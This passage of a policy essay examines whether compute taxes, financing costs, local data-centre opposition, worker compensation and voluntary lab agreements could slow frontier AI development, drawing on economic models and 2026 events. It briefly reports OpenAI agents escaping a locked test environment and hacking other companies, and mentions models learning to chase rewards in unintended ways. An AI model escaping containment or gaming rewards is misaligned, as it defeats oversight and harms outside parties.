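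Even with a low threshold, a tax could fall on the wrong thing if it covered only pretraining, the first stage of training. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet, 3.5 to 3.7, had almost the same pretraining loss, but their scores on Anthropic's capability index rose from 130 to 133 and then 140. The gap was larger between two OpenAI models, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. GPT-4.5 did better than o3 in pretraining but scored 137 on the index, compared with 149 for o3. Reinforcement learning made the difference. A tax on pretraining would probably have charged OpenAI more for the weaker model, and would have encouraged it to use more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan warns can teach models to chase rewards in ways their developers didn't intend.

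But developing better algorithms also takes compute. Laboratories run many experiments to find the best training methods before committing to a large run, as Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* explains. Whitfill and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI's final training runs used only about a tenth of its research compute. A tax on all research compute would apply to these experiments, unlike a tax on large runs alone.

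Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, gives a way to estimate the effect. The testing organisation METR had attributed 80 percent of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI itself. Tadepalli puts AI's share below half, because a laboratory whose researchers work faster has a strong reason to buy more compute to test their ideas. In the model Tadepalli uses, the speed of software progress is proportional to

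labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Under this formula, a laboratory that lost 20 percent of its research compute would improve its software about 10 percent more slowly for as long as the shortage lasted. If it lost half, its software would improve 27 percent more slowly. More labour could offset the loss, and AI now supplies some of that labour. But AI agents run on chips, so a broad compute tax would make them more expensive too.

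Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports OpenAI's claim that its progress in pretraining sped up sharply in 2026, mostly because of long-term investment in research and compute. Many algorithms also help more at larger scale. In Davidson's hypothetical example, one method makes a small training run 1.1 times as efficient and a very large run four times as efficient, so a laboratory that could afford only small runs would gain much less from it.

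So Kaplan's account is a strong argument against taxing the size of individual training runs, but a weaker one against taxing research compute as a whole. Kaplan also calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. A broad tax would probably cause a delay between the two estimates above, or three to seven weeks for a one-time loss of 20 percent.

### Catching up after a slowdown

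Even a tax that slows AI progress might only postpone it. If chips and ideas accumulate while the tax is in force, laboratories could use them all at once when it ends. People in AI policy call this unused capacity an overhang.

Suppose a laboratory's supply of chips doubles every six months, but a tax on research leads it to double its research compute only every nine. After two years, it has 16 times as many chips as it started with and uses 6.3 times as much compute for research. If the government then repeals the tax, the laboratory can move chips from customers to research and multiply its research compute by 2.5 almost immediately. Under the tax, that increase would have taken another 12 months. After repeal, the remaining delay is the time it takes to train the next model.

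A sudden jump could be more dangerous than steady progress because society would have little time to adapt to each new capability. The government might even have slowed development while the models were fairly harmless, and the models might then move quickly through the range of capabilities that had worried it.

The danger of a jump depends on what the government taxes. A tax on using chips for research leaves the chips in data centres, where they serve customers and remain available for research. A tax on buying chips reduces the number of chips that exist, so a laboratory that wants to catch up has to wait for factories, buildings and power. A purchase tax is therefore better at preventing a jump, but it does more harm to customers who have nothing to do with frontier research. A government could also phase out a research tax instead of ending it on one day.

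Ideas are harder to stockpile during a slowdown than chips. Researchers can keep thinking, but a method that helps only at large scale may look useless until someone tries it at that scale. Having the chips also doesn't guarantee a quick recovery. Transformer reported that the developers of Grok 4 pretrained it on more data than any earlier model, but reviewers did not find it markedly better than smaller rivals. Some observers suspect that it lacked algorithmic improvements other laboratories had made.

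Even if laboratories caught up completely, the delay might still have helped. Safety researchers would have had two more years to work, and in Gan's model what they learned would reduce the danger from every later system.

### The share falls of autumn 2026

The autumn of 2026 was a rough test of whether more expensive capital slows AI development. The Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5 percent on 5 November and closed about 12 percent below its October record, The Next Web reported. 24/7 Wall St. reported that chip companies lost a quarter of their value over October and November. Investors were worried about financing, the return on AI spending, and whether the Democrats' election victory would slow data centre construction, according to Reuters.

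There is no sign yet that the largest companies have cut their spending plans, but they have had little chance to do so. In October, before the November fall, Meta forecast that it would spend $135–145 billion in 2026, according to Exame's *Esse jovem de 16 anos fez o Claude criar slides* (2026). The other technology giants also published their forecasts before the fall, and the next regular ones are due in early 2027.

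Anthropic raised $81.3 billion from the public in the middle of the slump, so capital was still available to a leading laboratory. According to TechRadar's *Quote of the day by Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, however, the company is likely to receive a junk credit rating, which would make borrowing more expensive. OpenAI has delayed its listing from 2026 to 2027, citing economic conditions, regulation and its work on safety, so the fall in shares may have contributed.

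According to OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence*, the company released three new families of models between April and early September, the last of them GPT-6. GPT-6.2 followed in November. Anthropic's own charts include three unreleased models, from August, September and November. The November model is markedly better than the best one Anthropic has released, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

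This doesn't show that financial trouble can't slow AI development. Companies had ordered the chips behind these models long before the shares fell, and a laboratory that has nearly finished training a model has good reason to release it. If investors cut back in November 2026, the effect on models would probably appear in late 2027 or after. Demand was also still growing, which makes it easier to raise money in a falling market. OpenAI's business users made 3.5 times as many requests each to its frontier models in late November as in April.

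Moderately higher financing costs would add little to the yearly cost of chips, because chips have short lives. If investors require a return of 10 percent, a chip that lasts five years has to earn about 26.4 cents a year for each dollar it cost. If they require 12 percent, it has to earn about 27.7 cents, or 5 percent more. Most of that money goes toward replacing the chip, which is necessary whatever return investors require. For a building that lasts 20 years, the same change raises the required yearly earnings by 14 percent.

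With a fixed budget, a 5 percent increase in the cost of compute delays the next model by less than two weeks. In a serious slump, however, lenders and shareholders might refuse to fund some projects at any price, and compute growth itself would slow. Whitfill and colleagues find delays of years when compute growth slows.

### Whether expensive compute makes AI safer

A tax that delays AI might also change how much care laboratories take. In the full version of their model, Jensen and colleagues let each laboratory divide its compute between performance and safety. Performance, p, improves its chance of winning. Safety, s, is the odds that it avoids causing a disaster. If X_p and X_s are the amounts of compute it spends on each,

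p = B × X_p^β

s = A × X_s^α × p^(−θ)

A and B measure how productive the laboratory is. The exponents α and β measure how quickly safety and performance improve with compute, and θ measures how much harder a more capable system is to make safe. Between identical laboratories, more expensive compute makes a safe outcome more likely only if

θ > α/β

Suppose, for example, that α and β are both 0.5 and θ is 1.5. A laboratory that doubles its compute for both safety and performance lowers its odds of avoiding a disaster by 16 percent, because the extra performance creates more danger than the extra safety work removes. A tax that made the laboratory halve its compute for both would raise those odds by 19 percent. If θ were only 0.5, the same tax would lower them by 16 percent, because the cut in safety work would add more danger than the cut in performance removed.

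In the model, whether a compute tax would help depends on θ, and nobody knows θ for frontier AI. Jensen and colleagues point to early evidence that helpful and harmless language models improved at similar rates as they grew, but that evidence is from before companies began to deploy AI as autonomous agents. The model also has no calendar time, so it leaves out anything safety researchers might learn during a delay.

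Subsidising a single laboratory can make a disaster more or less likely, depending on the size of the subsidy. A large enough subsidy makes a disaster very unlikely, because rivals can no longer compete and the favoured laboratory can afford to spend heavily on safety. This result assumes that the laboratory cares only about winning. If it also wants advanced AI sooner for its own sake, it may spend the subsidy on speed. A small subsidy can make a disaster more likely by encouraging the favoured laboratory to race harder or its rivals to cut corners.

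Subsidising the more careful laboratory is only sometimes safer. It helps when only the winner can cause a disaster and the laboratories disagree strongly about how difficult safety is. If they differ instead in how bad they think a disaster would be, it is often better to subsidise the less worried one. That laboratory then feels less pressure to race, while its more careful rival won't abandon safety to keep up. Jensen and colleagues found these patterns by solving the model for many combinations of parameter values, but did not prove that they always hold.

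American expensing combines the two kinds of policy. It makes compute cheaper for the whole industry, but it helps a laboratory inside a profitable company, such as Google's, sooner than one that has yet to earn taxable profits. A 3 percent saving on chips is much too small to drive anyone out of the race, and the model gives no reason to think such a modest advantage is safe.

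## Compensation for those who bear the costs: data centres and displaced workers

Tax breaks on chips do little for a company that has nowhere to install them. In 2026 many Americans fought to keep data centres away, and workers who expect AI to take their jobs can also resist, through strikes, contracts and votes. If these groups resist because others collect the gains, sharing the gains with them could speed up AI development. President Trump made roughly this argument in October, when he urged developers to pay local people a "dividend" to get data centres built.

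### Who pays for the power lines

A utility that builds a power line recovers the cost from its customers over many years, at rates that regulators approve. If a $500 million line serves one data centre and the utility spreads the cost over a million households, each household pays $500 plus interest. If the developer cancels the project after the utility has built the line, other customers may have to pay for all of it. "It goes to the people, the consumers of the utility," one resident complained (Fortune, 2026).

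Data centres pay property tax to the local governments where they stand, so a household in the next county can help pay for the power line that serves one and receive none of the tax. Loudoun County, Virginia, gains more than most. Its roughly 233 data centre buildings paid about $1.2 billion in property tax in fiscal 2026, about 39 percent of the county's budget, according to Freedom Bunker's *Data Center Alley Goes Dark* (2026).

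Some states give up some tax revenue to attract developers. Pennsylvania exempts qualifying data centres from its 6 percent sales tax on computer equipment. IBTimes UK's *Pennsylvania AI Data Centre Firm Offers Eligible Households $10,000 if Project Opens* cites an official estimate that the exemption could cost nearly $1.9 billion over seven years.

In March 2026 large technology companies signed the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, promising to pay the full cost of bringing power to their sites and upgrading the grid. The pledge is voluntary, as InfoCom's *Ο Τραμπ ζητά «μέρισμα» από τα data centers προς τις τοπικές κοινότητες* (2026) notes. In July the White House announced that more than 200 utilities, states, cooperatives and developers had joined. Trump wrote in October that he was also requiring large new data centres to generate their own electricity, but he had issued no such order. The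 same month, the federal energy regulator rejected attempts to impose such a rule on the country's largest grid.

State rules have more force. From January, Virginia will require data centres to commit to 14-year power contracts and put up collateral of as much as $1.5 million per megawatt, or up to $750 million for a 500-megawatt campus. Rystad Energy's *Democrats Are About To Run 77% Of America's Data Center Pipeline* (2026) finds that states with over half of planned capacity have similar rules. These rules most affect developers who reserve power without knowing whether they will use it. Rystad Energy had already left most of those projects out of its forecast, so the rules may protect households without reducing the laboratories' compute by much.

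### How much opposition has blocked

Data Center Watch, a research project that tracks local opposition, counted at least 48 projects worth $156 billion that opponents blocked or stalled in 2025, Fortune reported. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) reported at least 75 more, worth about $130 billion, in three months. The count fell to 45 projects worth $68 billion the next quarter, according to Tom's Hardware's *Local opposition blocked 45 data center projects worth $68 billion* (2026).

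These totals probably exaggerate the lost capacity because they combine delays with cancellations. Exponent (2025), an engineering consultancy, examined an earlier edition and found that some "blocked" projects had met no local opposition. One developer had withdrawn a proposal and filed a similar one nearby. Even a real defeat may not be final. In October the developer Brian O'Neill withdrew a zoning appeal for a huge campus outside Philadelphia, but he is still suing the township to force approval and has another proposal in the same county, according to Philadelphia Magazine's *Suburban Philadelphians Are Fighting Against Data Centers. Can They Win?* (2026). In Saline, Michigan, residents voted against a $16 billion data centre, but construction began a few weeks later.

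Moratoria, which temporarily stop new applications or permits, have spread quickly. *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) reported that by August most states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause construction. In July New York became the first state to halt large data centres, for up to a year. Lawmakers in 14 other states considered bans or delays, but by then six of the bills had failed and a governor had vetoed another, according to S&P Global. Brookings found that a federal moratorium bill has attracted little support in Congress.

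Local bans have so far delayed few data centre projects. SemiAnalysis, a firm that researches chips and data centres, checked more than 300 bans against individual projects. Developers had planned about 21 gigawatts of capacity in the affected areas, but only three projects, totalling 2.3 gigawatts, were likely to be late. Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* explains that most bans did not apply to the site, permit or timing of the project they were supposed to stop.

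State pauses on new data centres could matter more. Nine states now have a governor or governor-elect who has imposed or promised one, and those states account for 41 percent of planned American capacity, according to Cleanview's *Newly Elected Governors Could Pause 41% of America's Planned Data Centers*. But that figure includes projects that need no further approval and others that developers may never build. Estimates of actual delay are much smaller.

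| Measure | Capacity | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Planned in states whose governor or governor-elect backs a pause | 158.6 GW | 41% of planned US capacity |
| Likely to be late because of local moratoria | 2.3 GW | 11% of capacity planned in those areas |
| Late if Texas pauses permits until September 2027 | about 3 GW | 2.5% of US additions expected in 2027–2030 |
| Missing at the end of 2029 if pauses last another year | about 7 GW | 4% of the installed capacity expected by then |

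The last two rows use Rystad Energy's forecasts. Texas is the main uncertainty. Its environmental regulator stopped issuing data centre permits in September and resumed in November, and the governor-elect, Gina Hinojosa, has promised a new pause from 19 January until the legislature passes protections for residents.

If a 4 percent shortage of data centres reduced frontier laboratories' compute by 4 percent, they would make up the loss in about nine days at the recent fivefold annual growth in training compute. If growth had slowed to a doubling every year, it would take three weeks. The laboratories might lose less by outbidding other customers for the remaining space. OpenAI could lose much more than the rest, because all its planned data centres are in states whose new governors campaigned for a pause.

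Any effect would come late. In *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan*, Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen (2026) estimate that about three quarters of the capacity due in the 20 largest state markets in 2027 is already under construction, but most of the capacity they expect in 2028 is not.

Besides opposition, developers face shortages of workers, gas turbines and grid connections, as The Week's *Data centers* describes. Rystad Energy expects slow construction to push nearly a third of the capacity it forecasts for 2027 and 2028 past its planned year, far more than the pauses will. If a project's turbines arrive a year late, a permit that arrives six months late does not delay it further, and paying residents for their consent would not speed it up.

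Some capacity will probably move away from states with a pause. Candidates who wanted a pause lost in Oklahoma, Florida and Alabama, and Cleanview suggests that developers might go there, or to Utah and West Virginia. Google announced a $15 billion investment in Malaysia in the week of the election, though nothing indicates that the money would otherwise have gone to a state with a pause. Moving takes time because the new site needs its own power and permits, and data centres face opposition in other countries too. Google recently halted work on two data centres in Finland after a local outcry led to an environmental review.

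### Hazle Township and the $10,000 offer

Hazle Township, in north-eastern Pennsylvania, is the best-known test of whether cash can change residents' minds about data centres. NorthPoint Development, a Missouri company, wants to build 15 data centre buildings there on about 1,300 acres. Amazon Web Services later emerged as the intended user.

In early 2025 NorthPoint initially asked the county to forgo all property tax on the new buildings for seven years and most of it for another three. After questions from the council, it reduced the request to 90 percent of the tax for the first seven years, as The Sunday Dispatch reported in *Luzerne County real estate tax break requested for 15-building data center*. In return it offered one-off payments of about $1.18 million. NorthPoint already had approval for a break on township and school taxes.

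Township officials rejected the project that autumn because it broke zoning rules. NorthPoint sued and lost, and the township then stopped accepting data centre applications for six months while it rewrote the rules, according to PhillyVoice's *A data center developer is offering $10,000 payments* (2026).

In June 2026 NorthPoint announced a much larger package, worth $165 million. The Sunday Dispatch's *Project Hazlenut developer anounces $165 million community benefits package proposal* lists its three parts:

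- $45 million for residents, or $10,000 for each of roughly 4,500 households, to spend as they liked
- $105 million for the township over 15 years, which could pay for a police force and lower rubbish-collection fees
- $15 million for community projects such as training and youth programmes

The whole package comes to about $37,000 per household, in a township where the median household earns $60,000 a year. The total is small for a developer, at about 1 percent of the cost of the data centre in Saline.

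Many residents called the offer a bribe, and others thought it was too low. Jeff Fasnacht, a retired teacher who lives near the site, expected his home to lose more than $10,000 in value. Every household would receive the same payment, but the noise and any fall in house prices would be worst next to the site, so the offer was least attractive to the people with the most reason to object. The payment was also uncertain. Households would get it only after the first building received its occupancy certificate, which NorthPoint expected in late 2027, and a township supervisor told a public meeting in August that he didn't know whether it would happen.

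NorthPoint has appealed, and the township's moratorium is due to end around the turn of the year. Township officials are also drafting zoning rules that could let the project go ahead, according to Știrile ProTV's *Motivul pentru care locuitorii unui oraș din SUA refuză*, citing PennLive. So far, neither the money for the township nor the cheques to households have won approval. If the project does go ahead, the township money may have mattered more.

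Trump has claimed that unpopular data centres become "extremely popular when a financial deal is struck". *Trump says data centers should pay locals to get them on side* (Collins, 2026) contrasts this claim with the reaction in Hazle. Events in Frederick County, Maryland, also count against it. The county announced a $110 million agreement with a developer on 1 September, including money for a school and a community centre. The county executive rejected the agreement two weeks later after a public outcry, according to The Western Journal's *'Pay the Community'*.

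Loudoun County, which depends on data centres more than almost anywhere, has imposed a one-year pause on new applications to build them. ServerNews' *Округ Лаудон в «Аллее дата-центров» ввёл годовой мораторий на подачу заявок* reports that seven of the nine members of the county's governing board voted for the pause. In October, Amazon agreed never to build data centres on a site there that had cost it $427 million, and gave the county land and cash worth about $70 million. Existing data centres will keep paying tax whether or not the county allows more, so a place already rich from them can afford to refuse new ones.

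Economists have found that offering payment can reduce support for an unwanted facility. In *The Cost of Price Incentives* (1997), Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee surveyed Swiss residents about a nuclear waste store planned for their area. About 51 percent said they would accept it without payment, but only 25 percent would accept it when the question included yearly compensation of several thousand dollars. Raising the offer changed almost nobody's mind. Frey and Oberholzer-Gee concluded that payment had weakened people's sense of civic duty. Few Americans seem to feel a civic duty to host a data centre, so an offer of payment should lose less support in Hazle, but the talk of bribery suggests that a larger offer might still not win residents over.

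Paying for the damage that data centres cause may work better than paying for consent. Most of the winning candidates for governor in November wanted data centres to pay their grid costs, so Rystad Energy expects the elections to affect the conditions for building data centres more than the pace of growth. Barkin and colleagues are less worried about candidates who set conditions than about those who want a pause. A developer can pay for a grid upgrade or change its cooling system and then build, but payment doesn't help if the permit office has stopped issuing permits. Covering these costs is the most plausible way for fairer distribution to speed up AI development, though judging by the estimates above, it would save weeks at most.

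### Threshing machines and the riots of 1830

In 1830, farm labourers across the south and east of England stopped the use of threshing machines by force. Threshing, which separates grain from the stalks, had given them much of their winter work until farmers bought machines to do it. The labourers smashed the machines, burned barns and demanded higher wages. Threatening letters were signed with the name of an invented leader, Captain Swing.

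*Rage Against the Machines* (Caprettini and Voth, 2020) tested whether the machines had caused the unrest. Nobody had recorded which parishes used them, so Caprettini and Voth searched old newspapers for farm advertisements that mentioned one, then compared those parishes with a list of almost 3,000 incidents between 1830 and 1832. About 26 percent of parishes with an advertised machine had a riot, roughly twice the rate elsewhere.

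Farmers might have bought threshing machines because their workers were already troublesome, in which case the conflict would have led to the machines. Caprettini and Voth addressed this by comparing parishes with different soil. Heavy soil suited wheat, which the machines threshed better than other grains, so farmers on heavy soil had more reason to buy one. Parishes with heavier soil had more machines and more riots. This is good evidence that the machines caused unrest, unless wheat farming angered labourers for some other reason.

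The machines provoked less rioting where workers could find other jobs nearby, and more where landowners had enclosed the common land, which had given poor families another source of food and income. This supports the idea that compensation can reduce resistance, because labourers rioted more when they had fewer other ways to support themselves. However, Caprettini and Voth measured the effect of other work and access to land, not of cash payments.

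The government hanged 19 rioters and transported nearly 500 to Australia, but threshing machines did not return on their old scale for years, according to the historians Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé in *Captain Swing* (1969). The rioters had delayed the use of a machine that had existed since the 1780s, but they had much less influence over what engineers invented next.

### What union contracts restrict

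Modern agreements on automation also deal almost entirely with how the technology is used. The Writers Guild of America, the Hollywood screenwriters' union, won rules on AI in 2023 after a 148-day strike. Studios can't treat AI as a writer or use its text to reduce a writer's credit or pay. They can't require writers to use AI, and they must disclose when material they give writers was generated by AI. Writers may use AI if the studio agrees.

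The one part of the deal that touched on AI development was the use of scripts to train models. The two sides did not settle it, and the union only reserved the right to object.

American dockworkers on the Atlantic and Gulf coasts struck for three days in October 2024 and approved a six-year contract the following February. The contract raises wages by about 62 percent and bars fully automated port equipment. Employers can introduce partly automated machines only after agreeing on staffing with the union.

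By contrast, in a 1960 agreement the dockworkers' union on the Pacific coast gave up many of its rules against labour-saving methods, and employers promised in return about $29 million over five and a half years for early retirement and guaranteed earnings. Shipping companies could then handle cargo with fewer workers, just as containers were beginning to spread. This is the clearest case here of shared gains speeding up a technology. The dockworkers had the power to refuse and a binding contract, unlike the households in Hazle, who had a promise from a developer they distrusted.

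These contracts sped up adoption in some cases and slowed it in others. They could affect the development of frontier AI only indirectly. If enough employers agreed to use less AI, laboratories would expect lower sales, investors would fund fewer data centres, and the next model would have less compute.

The effect shrinks at each of these steps. The screenwriters' and Atlantic dockworkers' contracts cover about 60,000 people, fewer than one in 2,500 American workers. Only about a tenth of American workers belong to a union, and unions are rare among programmers, who are some of AI's heaviest users. If contracts nevertheless reduced the laboratories' expected revenue by 5 percent, and the laboratories cut their compute by the same percentage, they would make up the loss in under two weeks at the recent rate of growth. They might even move chips from serving customers to research, as they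 might under a tax on output.

Workers could slow AI development more by influencing governments than by bargaining with their own employers. A law against replacing certain workers would apply to every company in the country, and politicians who feared unemployment might also limit the training of AI models. It therefore matters whether support for displaced workers would weaken their opposition.

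### Basic income: freedom to refuse or a reason to give in

Supporters of a universal basic income see it as a source of independence, which the political philosopher Karl Widerquist calls the power to say no. People who can pay the rent without a job can turn down bad work, stay on strike longer or leave to retrain. In The New Republic's *The Left-Wing Policy That AI Evangelists Suddenly Love*, Natalie Foster of the Economic Security Project compares a basic income to a trampoline that lets people build lives of "agency and dignity".

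Critics think compensating displaced workers would make automation easier to impose. Ava Liu, a researcher in law and technology at Harvard, argues in *Beyond Redistribution* that companies could automate more aggressively if they knew the state would support the people they dismissed. A few owners would still control the technology and decide how to use it. Liu points out that a fund proposed by Sam Altman would have paid only $13,500 a year after ten years.

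Saffron Huang made a related argument at an Asterisk Magazine panel in October 2025. Huang said that governments now need taxes from people's work, but that if machines did nearly all of it, people would depend on payments they had little power to defend. The journalist Kelsey Piper worried, as Trammell and Ho do, about people losing the power to stop production. Huang again preferred predistribution.

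Nick Allardice, who runs the charity GiveDirectly, was less worried about this distant problem than about people who are poor now. He described the charity's long trial in Kenya, in which some villages received a lump sum and others received the same amount in monthly payments over three years. People who got the lump sum did better on almost every measure because they invested it. The trial is evidence that capital can make poor people more independent, but it took place in an economy where their work was still useful.

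Both sides could be right at different times. While employers still need workers, a basic income lets people hold out for better terms, which could slow the adoption of AI. Once employers no longer need workers, refusing to work achieves nothing, and the payment mainly makes the loss of a job easier to accept. A government that waited for mass unemployment before introducing a basic income would miss the period when the payment would give workers the most bargaining power.

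It also matters whether people lose the money by opposing AI development. In Hazle, residents get $10,000 only if the data centre opens. A true basic income would be paid whether or not recipients opposed AI, so they would have no direct reason to support it. A dividend from a public fund of AI shares is closer to the Hazle offer, because it would grow with the industry.

### What the public wants

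In the September 2026 poll, most Americans said AI is developing too fast, and most have favoured slower development for years. In a 2023 survey for the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, 72 percent wanted to slow AI development down and 8 percent wanted to speed it up. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80 percent wanted to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9 percent preferred to develop it as fast as possible.

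These answers don't show how much people would give up for a slower pace. Data centres are a more concrete test because they impose costs on people who live nearby. An ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos poll in October found that 72 percent of respondents, and 58 percent of Republicans, opposed a new data centre where they lived. The opposition is not limited to people's own neighbourhoods, since only 30 percent wanted more data centres built in the country.

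None of these polls asked whether a payment would change people's minds. The closest evidence from elections comes from *Costly Jobs* (Margalit, 2011), which compared how American counties voted in the presidential elections of 2000 and 2004. President Bush lost more support where more workers had lost jobs to foreign competition, but he lost less where the government had approved more of those workers for income support and retraining.

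Compensation can therefore soften a political backlash, at least when it reaches people whose losses money can partly make up for. It would probably do more to win over a worker worried about wages than a voter who wants slower AI because they fear a catastrophe, since a payment would not make the catastrophe less likely.

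## Agreements among companies to go slower in 2026

Laboratories could also agree to slow down without changing who owns them or who keeps the profit. In 2026 the heads of several American laboratories said they wanted a slower pace, and their proposals became more specific between July and December. No laboratory has yet accepted a limit on speed that a rival could enforce.

### What each statement committed anyone to

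In June, Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same, according to Lawfare, a publication on law and security. The offer did not commit Anthropic to slowing down unless its rivals did too.

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment and hacked at least two other companies. Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The pause seems to have been short, since OpenAI had released GPT-6 by early September.

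A week after the disclosure, employees of the leading laboratories published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development in case that became necessary. They didn't ask any company to slow down. More than 1,200 people, including senior executives, had signed by the next day (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The programmer Simon Willison later gave the number as 1,324.

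Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, did ask for that on 12 September. He wanted an extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities, and proposed three steps:

- Each laboratory gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have.
- Laboratories in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress.
- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

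Anthropic committed only to the first step. Altman promised the same access at OpenAI, and Musk wrote that Amodei was right, according to Financial Express' *We must slow the pace*. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also backed a version of the plan, according to Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (2026).

On 29 September, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company agreed to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check the controls, bring in an outside auditor and give a board committee oversight. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court (Hindustan Times, *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*). The accord does not mention how fast the companies may develop AI. Basu (2026), in *Trump's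 AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as pressing ahead, sounding optimistic and self-policing.

On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that laboratories agree on a series of limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. A laboratory would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. They suggested measuring ability by how well a model predicts text. Kaplan replied on 4 December by releasing Anthropic's record of pretraining loss. He offered to collaborate but objected that laboratories could easily game the measure. Neither company has promised to stop at any particular level.

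### When rivals hold back without a contract

Fear of a shared disaster might make companies hold back even if nobody can enforce a promise to do so. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, works out when two profit-seeking firms would do this.

Each firm chooses a speed between zero and one, and can change it at any time in response to the other. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and institutions, rises at a fixed speed g that is slower than the firms' top speed. If the more capable firm is above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. They can avoid this by pacing, which means advancing only as fast as the threshold.

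At top speed, a firm's progress makes its profit grow at rate α, and its rival's progress reduces that rate by β. In the simplest version, the risk of disaster is a constant λ per year whenever the leading firm is above the threshold. Two comparisons then determine what the firms do.

- If both race instead of pacing, each firm's profit grows faster by (1 − g)(α − β). When λ is smaller than this, racing is worth more to both of them, so neither would keep to a slower pace.
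- If a leader at the threshold slows down while its rival keeps racing, the leader's profit grows more slowly by (1 − g)α. When λ is larger than this, slowing down is worth it anyway.

Suppose α is 40 percent a year, β is 20 percent, and the safety threshold rises at half of top speed. The two cutoffs are then 10 and 20 percent a year. With a discount rate of 25 percent, the firms' prospects are as follows.

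| Risk of disaster above the threshold | Value to each firm if both pace, in years of current profit | Value if both race | Possible outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% a year | 6.7 | 10 | Racing |
| 15% a year | 6.7 | 5 | Racing or pacing |
| 25% a year | 6.7 | 3.3 | Pacing |

At 15 percent, both firms would be a third better off if both paced, but each still races if it expects the other to. When the two are level, one firm can't remove the danger by slowing down alone, because its rival's model keeps moving above the threshold. An announcement could be useful at 15 percent, since it might change what each firm expects of the other, but at 5 percent it would achieve nothing.

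Even when the risk is high, however, the leader may prefer to keep racing if safety is already far behind, because waiting for it to catch up would mean giving up too much growth and facing too much danger in the meantime. Impatience also makes pacing harder to sustain if the danger grows as capability pulls further ahead of safety. A higher cost of capital could therefore weaken restraint between laboratories even as it made their compute more expensive.

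Secrecy also makes pacing harder to sustain, because a firm that hides its new models for a while can build a lead before its rival reacts. In the example, with a risk of 15 percent a year, the firms can sustain pacing if models stay hidden for less than about four years. With a risk of 11 percent, that falls to about eight months. Fudenberg and Koh also find that if models stay hidden for any time at all, both firms could still race, however high the risk.

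Laboratories keep strong models to themselves. In early December, Anthropic still had an unreleased model from August. Amodei's first step, giving outside evaluators employee-like access, could shorten the delay before outsiders learn about such models. That could make a slowdown easier to sustain, even though the step doesn't limit any company's speed. But Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the access has already turned out narrower than promised, partly because laboratories want to protect their intellectual property.

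The model probably differs most from the real industry in assuming that both firms agree on the size of the risk. If one laboratory's leaders believed it was 5 percent and another's believed it was 25 percent, the first would race whatever the second did. The real industry also has more than two laboratories, and one that keeps racing can make the agreement fail for the rest.

### One laboratory's restraint, and the accord

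Gan estimates that if only one of three laboratories slowed to the pace set by the common rule, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 percent to roughly 56 percent, compared with 6 percent under the rule. Slowing alone would achieve only about 27 percent of the rule's reduction in risk.

Most of this shortfall arises because one laboratory accounts for only a third of the industry's hazard. If it nearly stopped its capability research and its rivals carried on as before, the probability would fall to about 61 percent. The rivals do slow down somewhat, because they are now more likely to win the prize and have more to lose in a catastrophe.

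If the restraint is less drastic, rivals might speed up instead. A rival whose chances have improved has more to lose, but another month of speed also adds more to its chance of winning. In Gan's model, the second effect is stronger if the prize is worth less than N(N − 2) times each laboratory's business, where N is the number of laboratories. The threshold is three times for three laboratories, which is exactly the size of the prize in the baseline, and eight times for four.

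Redistribution could therefore make laboratories less likely to slow down when a rival slows slightly. If half of the prize went to outsiders, all three laboratories would go slower from the start, but each would speed up a little if a rival slowed slightly.

The accord lets each laboratory decide how much compute goes to capability research, so a laboratory still gains as much as before by moving a month faster. Gan therefore expects the race to continue as fast as before, though the accord's audits might lower the risk by making laboratories take more care.

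Safety measures could even bring AI sooner. In one of Gan's calculations, every laboratory must devote 25 percent of its compute to safety instead of 5. The racing laboratories then put all the rest into capability research, leaving none for customers, which by the model's formula shortens the takeoff period from 18 months to just under 16. The probability of catastrophe still falls, to about 54 percent. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a measure that reduced λ could also speed up development by removing the fear that makes firms pace themselves.

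### Anthropic's six weeks

Anthropic is testing what one laboratory's restraint achieves. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on the same day as OpenAI's proposal, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, according to the passage reproduced in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). No incident had prompted the delay. Amodei said Anthropic would extend it if progress by January was unsatisfactory, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report.

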